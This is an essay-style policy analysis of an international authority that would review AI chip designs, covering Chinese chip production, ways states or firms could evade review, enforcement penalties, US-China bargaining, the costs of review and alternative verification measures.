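Estimates of China's AI chip output vary. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia is thought to have shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Bloomberg reported a few months after Kessler's testimony that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese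 suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market this year, while the foreign share falls from 34 to 21 per cent.

The forecast is good evidence that China depends less on foreign chips, but weaker evidence that Chinese chips are as good as foreign ones. Nvidia would lose market share in China whenever the US or Chinese government restricted its sales, even if Huawei's chips had not improved.

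Chipmaking equipment is probably China's greatest weakness. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, enforcement that depends on ASML could weaken around Ansari's pessimistic date.

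Other governments could easily detect Chinese production, because SMIC's factories are large and well known, and laboratories can buy Huawei's products and take them apart. Stopping production would be much harder. China's computing would be less efficient, but a country with plenty of power stations can supply the extra electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips had 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used 3.9 times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for each calculation.

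Strict enforcement could also make the problem worse. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the rival's innovation, while lax ones allow constant evasion. The authority would face the same trade-off, because every Chinese design it refused would give Chinese designers another reason to move from TSMC to SMIC. The American foundry rules of November 2026 may already be having this effect.

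### A secret factory

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it infeasible today for a state or company to build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide. They expect that to remain true for the next few years. A leading-edge factory costs roughly 20 billion dollars. Each EUV machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular attention from ASML's engineers, so ASML would know where its machines were.

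However, the evader would not need many wafers. About 170 would hold 10,000 processors the size of the H100 if none were faulty, and a large factory processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. Slipping an unapproved design into a known factory would therefore be far cheaper than building a secret one, so inspectors should probably put more effort into counting wafers and masks than into searching for secret factories.

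Employees could also report violations. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and it lists new chips made without the required security features as an example of what they might report. A secret production run would involve enough engineers to create a real risk that one of them would report it.

### Chips already in use

A ban on new masks does not affect the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist. A company whose design was refused could buy or rent older chips that nobody reviewed.

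The draft treaty deals with these chips separately. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared data centre and list its chips. They would then have to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

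The difficulty is finding undeclared chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a named company. They think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as the H100, 1 per cent of them could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days.

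Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible from space. A program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks from outside like an ordinary air-conditioned building. But they would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so an evader would have to link many containers and accept slower training. These figures are for data centres that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

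Smuggling adds to the hidden stock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At the 2025 price of an H100, that would be about 5,000 chips. American authorities broke up the network only after it had operated for months.

Time favours the authority here. The old stock would matter less each year as it wore out, provided the authority controlled the replacements.

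### Weaker chips in larger numbers

An evader could also use chips that the authority does not review. Gomes quotes an earlier warning that people without the best chips have an incentive to use more of the weaker ones. The table shows how many units of each of three other Nvidia products would match 10,000 H100s, based on their peak 16-bit speeds and maximum power consumption.

| Chip | Manufacturing process | Trillion operations a second | Number needed | Power for the chips alone |
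|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5-nanometre family | 989 | 10,000 | 7 megawatts |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nanometres | 312 | 31,700 | 13 megawatts |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nanometres | 125 | 79,200 | 24 megawatts |
| GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card (2022) | 5-nanometre family | 165 | 59,900 | 27 megawatts |

A company or state could avoid review more easily by using weaker chips made on an older process, but it would need a large data centre that is harder to hide. The V100, for example, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000, well below the American limit of 4,800, and several companies besides TSMC can make chips of that generation. An evader using V100s would need nearly eight times as many chips and more than three times as much electricity. A data centre that size would draw well over 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites become useful for detection.

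Graphics cards are more worrying because millions of people buy them. The RTX 4090 is above the American TPP limit, so it would escape review only if the authority exempted consumer cards. At its launch price of 1,599 dollars, 59,900 cards would cost about 96 million dollars, while 10,000 H100s would cost more than 300 million at 2025 prices. But each card has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and its links are about 14 times slower, so many of the cards would spend much of their time waiting for data from the others.

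Sales records might reveal a purchase of 60,000 cards by one buyer, but probably not if the buyer spread it across hundreds of shops. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. Under the draft treaty, members need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales.

Owners of reprogrammable chips, known as FPGAs, can rewire the circuits after manufacture, so they could configure a chip for AI after reviewers had approved it for use in telephone networks. This flexibility makes FPGAs slow. Intel's Stratix 10 NX, an FPGA designed partly for AI, peaks at 143 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so matching one H100 would take about 14. FPGAs are also expensive and hard to program, and few evaders would choose them while graphics cards were on sale.

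### Penalties

Koopmanschap and Barten's survey covers ways to detect and stop a violation, such as halting a factory's production or cutting the power to a data centre, but it does not specify how members should respond to a violation. The authority would therefore have to take its penalties from national law and the draft treaty.

National law should be enough to enforce approval against a company. Courts could fine the company, seize the chips and prosecute its managers, and the authority could suspend its other approvals. Suspension might deter Nvidia more than any fine, because a few months without approvals could make it miss a whole generation of chips.

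How large a penalty must be depends on the chance of getting caught. If *p* is that chance, *L* the loss when caught and *G* the gain from succeeding, cheating does not pay on average when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the loss from being caught only has to exceed the gain from getting away with it to deter cheating. If they catch one in ten, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain. A government that believed its survival depended on leading in AI might value the gain so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it.

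Under MIRI's draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Members may also freeze assets, impose visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member may sabotage or destroy AI hardware by cyberattack or military force, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

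These penalties would be hard to use against China and the United States, the two states that matter most. Each could use the council's consensus rule to block a finding against itself, and each could also block a surprise inspection on its territory. The draft relies on their intelligence agencies instead, but an agency can only discover a violation, and the remaining responses would be unilateral sanctions or force. Force is also badly suited to design review, because the draft permits it only to stop the development of superintelligence, and refusing to submit a chip design does not prove that a country is developing it.

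Sanctions also invite retaliation. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which chipmakers and their suppliers need. In October 2025 it announced export controls on rare earths that covered some chipmaking uses, then suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China also threatened countermeasures against the American chip rules of November 2026.

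A state could leave the treaty instead of breaking it. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or disable them permanently. A state leaving in order to build AI would be the least likely to comply. The drafters suggest making withdrawal harder in advance, for example by fitting new chips with locks that need continued approval from several members. Those locks would be part of the design, so reviewers would have to check them before manufacture.

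### Reasons to join

Most countries have no advanced chip factories and would mainly want to buy chips. Under Article VI, they would normally get them by joining the treaty. But non-members could still rent chips in member countries through the cloud, as long as their use followed the treaty's rules. This access makes the treaty less harsh but gives countries less reason to join. The drafters mention cutting it off as a further step.

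A chip company would gain if one approval let it sell in every member country. Nvidia now has to satisfy American export officials and Chinese security regulators separately, and their demands conflict. It might accept a slow review in return for predictable access to China, but it would be less keen if the authority added a third set of rules.

The United States and China could each gain assurance that the other is holding back its chips. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Neither country therefore has much reason to hold back its own chips unless it can see that the other is doing the same.

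### The bargain between the United States and China

China would presumably want EUV machines and an end to American chip controls. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese factories and access to Huawei's designs. Each would prefer the other to go first. If ASML delivered the machines, China could use them for many years after expelling the inspectors. If China opened its factories first, the United States could learn the factories' weaknesses and still refuse to sell the machines.

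The draft treaty favours the United States on this point, because equipment sales between members need the council's consensus. China could join, accept the inspectors and never receive an EUV machine. China would also have less to gain from the deal each year as its own equipment improved.

The two governments could trade in small steps, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped cooperating. Chips are a better first offer than chipmaking equipment because they lose their value sooner. The United States could allow the sale of a fixed number of approved chips for each year that inspectors worked in SMIC's factories. If the arrangement lasted, it could then allow sales of older chipmaking equipment.

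Nothing published suggests that the two governments have discussed such a trade. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that at a summit in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, with more talks due in November. Chip controls were largely absent from the summit. A design authority would need export controls related to national security to be negotiable, but the US trade representative said that his side had taken them "off the table", according to The Korea Times.

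The November talks also seem to have avoided chips. Shortly beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned chips, HeadTopics reports.

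The leaders may have discussed chips in private. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said publicly after the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump had suggested to Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such decisions determine which chips China may buy, but they would give China no say over American designs.

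Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The experts VOA interviewed expected a way to report incidents, not comprehensive rules for AI. Joint review of chip designs would be a much larger step than agreeing to report incidents, because each country would have to show the other some of its most valuable industrial secrets.

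## What would review cost, and would other controls do more?

Even a review that the United States and China both accepted would have to be worth its cost. Nobody has published a cost estimate, but industry data allow a rough one.

### How many designs would need review?

There is no known public count of the AI chip designs that reach tape-out each year. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted 151 companies offering more than 290 AI processors in the second quarter of 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *JPR releases Q2’26 AIP Quarterly Update report* (2026). Assuming each processor stays on sale for three years, about 100 new ones appear each year. Many are for cars, robots and factories, and the authority could exempt them.

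Products also outnumber designs. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists eight products from the H100's generation, including the slower H800 and H20, that all use essentially the same processor. The survey covers about 50 companies, roughly half of which make chips for data centres. If each of those finished one design a year, the authority would receive about 25 designs a year. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* lists just over 180 AI accelerators from the deep learning era, or about 13 a year if the era began in 2012.

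One design a year is a reasonable assumption for the leading companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described a "one-year rhythm", as Constellation Research's *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera* reported. But Meta can ship a new chip about every six months, according to its *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), because it builds each one from several small dies, called chiplets, that it can upgrade separately.

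A single release may contain several designs. Nvidia's Rubin platform needed six new chips, according to *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* (Tom's Hardware). Only one of them is a GPU, but an authority that limited the links between GPUs would also have to examine the switch that connects them.

Most designs would need at least one revision and come back for another review. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four revisions, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Intel first switched on its Sapphire Rapids server processor in June 2020 and was still changing the design and masks two years later, as SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022) describes. If each of the 25 designs needed two revisions, reviewers would examine 75 layouts a year.

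Many designs might arrive for review together. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The number of designs may also grow. TSMC says its 2-nanometre process has had four times as many tape-outs (finished designs sent for manufacture) as its 3-nanometre process had at the same stage, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*, although that figure covers chips of all kinds.

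### The cost of reviewers and late changes

Suppose a new design takes 20 reviewers three months, a revision takes five reviewers one month, and each reviewer costs $400,000 a year, including equipment. Under these three assumptions, the authority would need about 146 reviewers and $58 million a year, or $2.3 million for each new design and its revisions.

A custom AI chip can easily cost more than $100 million to develop (Schirrmeister, Horner and Koelling, 2025, *10 Tips for First-Pass Silicon Success in AI Chip Development*). The review would add about 2 per cent to a $100 million project. A widely quoted 2018 estimate of development costs was much higher, at $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip, but Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* casts doubt on this figure because hardly anyone would make such chips at that price.

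The review might need to be much more thorough than assumed. According to Siemens, 60 to 70 per cent of the engineering effort in a chip project goes into verification. If costs are proportional to effort, the developer of a $100 million chip spends at least $60 million on verification, about 25 times the assumed cost of the review. If reviewers needed ten times as long, the review would cost $23 million a design, which a small company might not be able to afford.

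Late changes to a chip design are expensive even without a regulator. Siemens says a set of masks for a 3-nanometre chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and warns that one revision can make a company lose a whole product cycle. If reviewers ask for a change before the masks are made, the company avoids paying for a second set but may still lose the product cycle.

### A three-month review of a yearly chip

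Delay would probably cost far more than the reviewers. Take an imaginary company under these assumptions:

- It releases a new chip every 12 months and sells $20 billion worth a year, at a steady rate.
- Each new chip gives buyers 30 per cent more computing for their money, the yearly improvement that Epoch AI found for leading AI chips.
- While a new chip is delayed, customers spend the same amount on the old one.
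- The review takes three months, and the company's engineers start on the next chip in the meantime.

If the review starts when the design is finished, the chip comes out three months late. During that time, customers spend $5 billion on old chips and get 23 per cent less computing than they would from the new ones. The loss is equivalent to about $1.15 billion, or nearly 6 per cent of the year's spending.

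The reviewers could instead work alongside the company's own verification. They would start with the architecture and read the code as engineers wrote it, but they would still have to compare the final layout with the code after tape-out. If that took two weeks, the loss would be about $180 million.

A third option is to let the foundry make a small number of test chips during the review, but forbid mass production. Nvidia's Rubin chips were in TSMC's factory the year before their planned mass production, so there may be enough time for a review. The drawback is that unapproved chips would exist, and a refusal would waste the masks used to make them.

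| Timing of the review | Delay if the design passes | Loss to buyers | Cost of correcting a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the design is finished | Three months | $1.15 billion | Redesign and further delay, but no new masks |
| Alongside the company's verification | Two weeks | $180 million | Mostly changes to the code |
| While the foundry makes test chips | None | None | New masks and further delay |

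The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the engineers had to wait for approval before starting the next chip, the company would release one every 15 months. In five years it would complete four generations instead of five, and buyers would get 2.9 times as much computing for their money instead of 3.7 times. Two revisions that each needed a full review would add another six months, so reviewers should recheck only what has changed.

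The example probably overstates the loss to the world, because TSMC cannot make enough advanced chips to meet demand. If one company missed its production slot, TSMC could use the wafers for another company's AI chips. But the applicant might lose more than the example suggests, because it might have to wait longer than three months for another slot.

Some of the review time might also add no delay. In a 2024 industry survey, 75 per cent of chip projects were behind schedule, so reviewers would sometimes be waiting for the company.

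### Objections to giving an authority this power

Delay could do more damage than the example shows, because AI models change faster than chips. Meta says that hardware often reaches production two years after its design, by which time the work it was meant for may have changed substantially. Meta was explaining its own schedule, not criticising regulation, but a chip held up for three months by review would also arrive slightly less suited to its task, as well as late. This is a strong objection to a review that starts at tape-out, but a much weaker one if most of the review happens earlier and the authority keeps to its deadlines.

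Review would also burden start-ups more than large companies. Nvidia could keep selling its existing chips during a review, but a start-up may have nothing else to sell. If it employed 200 engineers at $300,000 a year each, a three-month wait would cost $15 million in pay alone. The authority could charge small companies less and exempt weaker chips, and a ready-made security block would save small companies design work. But none of these measures would help a start-up that ran out of money while waiting for approval of a powerful chip.

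Vipra, a researcher at a Brazilian law school, makes the fullest argument against controls inside chips in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. The paper objects mainly to American plans for chips that outsiders can monitor or switch off. Vipra expects such controls to harm new competitors in an AI market that is already very concentrated. Licences that restrict how customers use a chip would resemble the software locks on films and music, which tied customers to particular providers.

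Vipra's larger worry is function creep, the use of a power beyond its original purpose. Police may introduce facial recognition to find missing children and later use it for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government that could shut down dangerous computing could also shut down computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of a company it disliked.

Baker and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to verification, also warn that it could concentrate power and hinder innovation. They would limit it to computing that uses thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chip. These limits are sensible, but members of the authority could later vote to loosen them. A technical limit, such as requiring chips to have a meter but not a remote switch, would be safer because a later government could not turn off chips already sold,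 even if the rules had changed to allow it.

A design review does not itself control chips in use, so it would give the authority less power than the remote switches Vipra fears. But the authority could still stop a company or country from getting any new chips. This power would grow as old chips wore out, and one authority would hold it over every member.

Vipra also objects to one country setting rules for everyone else. If the United States required monitoring in everyone's chips, other countries could not tell whether it was also making unmonitored chips for itself, or had kept a back door that only it knew about. An international review would answer part of this objection, since reviewers from several countries could inspect American designs too. It would not help countries that had no engineers on the review teams and no vote on the criteria.

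The disagreement is partly about whether states need trust before they can make an agreement. Vipra argues from research in international relations that they do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that good verification can help bring about an agreement. Both could be right about different methods. A state can accept a power meter in a data centre without much trust, but it would need much more trust to show a rival its chip designs. Vipra's argument therefore counts more against design review than against most other kinds of verification.

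Countries that disliked the rules could also develop chips outside them. India, China and the EU are already promoting RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute, partly to depend less on foreign suppliers such as Arm and Intel.

### What other controls can detect

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying an agreement, which they call layers. One relies on security features inside chips, two on devices outside them, and three on people. If fully developed, each layer could in principle verify an agreement without the others. Design review directly supports only the layer inside the chip.

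No layer is devoted to a chip register or data-centre inspections, but both support several layers. Model tests show whether a model is dangerous, and the layers help to show that the developer has submitted the right model for testing.

| Control | What it can detect | How soon it could work | Does it cover chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Missing safety functions, undeclared access | One to four years, then longer for new chips to spread | No |
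| Chip register | Declared chips that have moved or disappeared | Soon, if owners declare their chips | Yes, if declared |
| Data-centre inspections | False counts of chips, removal of chips | At once | Yes, at known sites |
| Devices that intercept data | Differences between declared and actual use | Under two years to design and test one version | Yes, in many cases |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the owner has not accounted for | After more research | Yes |
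| Tests of models before release | Dangerous abilities in a model | Basic tests soon, reliable ones later | Yes, whatever chips the developer used |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Almost at once | Yes |

Most of the dates are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from 2024, which assume strong political support. Several alternatives could begin before the first approved chip left a factory, and they would also cover existing chips.

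One reason for optimism about design review is that new chip designs can take over sales within a few years, even though the old chips keep running. By January 2026 the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, brought in less than 10 per cent of the company's AI revenue, while the much newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

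Inspectors could use power meters to check a chip without trusting it. They would estimate from the readings how much computing a data centre had done, then ask the developer to account for it. They could rerun random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and the inspectors can confirm 7 million of them. The remaining 200,000 would be enough for about 7 × 10²³ operations at the chips' 16-bit peak, far too few to hide a training run that reached the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

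The main difficulty is that a state that wants to cheat might submit code or data designed to fool the reruns. Baker and colleagues list testing for such tricks as an unsolved problem. Inspectors could also limit the links between groups of chips using equipment outside the chips, instead of relying on limits built into them. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to visit and monitor the chips.

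Model tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. An agreement could require a developer to test how much a model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce any serious risk before releasing it widely. Reviewing the design of a general-purpose chip can't measure that risk. But a model can be dangerous before release, for example if someone steals it. Scher and Thiergart also considered the science of testing immature in 2024.

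Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it. Interviews fail if staff lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's permission, although they may be unable to share their evidence.

Hidden data centres remain the biggest gap. Koopmanschap and Barten find that proposals for AI agreements focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Epoch AI has located 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. A design review would not help find hidden chips at first, and location checks in new chips would help only gradually. If the authority's members had limited money and political support, a register and a search for undeclared chips would be a better use of both.

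### When design review is necessary

Design review is almost indispensable when a state has to rely on the data a rival's chips record about themselves. If China agreed to limit its training runs and the United States used meters inside Huawei's chips to check, American reviewers would need to know that the meters worked. China would need the same assurance if it relied on meters in Nvidia chips in American data centres.

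If Chinese data centres used Nvidia chips, the United States might trust the meters without a new review, but China would still want to check the chips for back doors. A design review could therefore be needed to protect the chips' owner even when the inspector already trusted the supplier.

Baker and colleagues think functions inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. This matters most if an agreement sets a tight limit. If a state may use 100,000 chips for a permitted purpose and none for a forbidden one, a power meter with a 5 per cent error could miss forbidden use equivalent to 5,000 chips. If the agreement only has to rule out training runs that need half the chips, the same meter would be good enough.

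Design review adds much less if inspectors rely on data-centre visits, people and devices outside the chip. Reviewers might still have to confirm that no data could bypass a device, but they could skip reviewing most of the chip, as with a FlexHEG.

The devices would need their own review, because each side would worry that the other had built in a way to spy or cheat. This would be easier than reviewing a new AI chip every year, because the two sides could choose a simple design together, publish it, and keep using it as AI chips changed. No company would have to reveal its next product, and a slow review would not delay new AI chips as long as the existing devices still worked with them.
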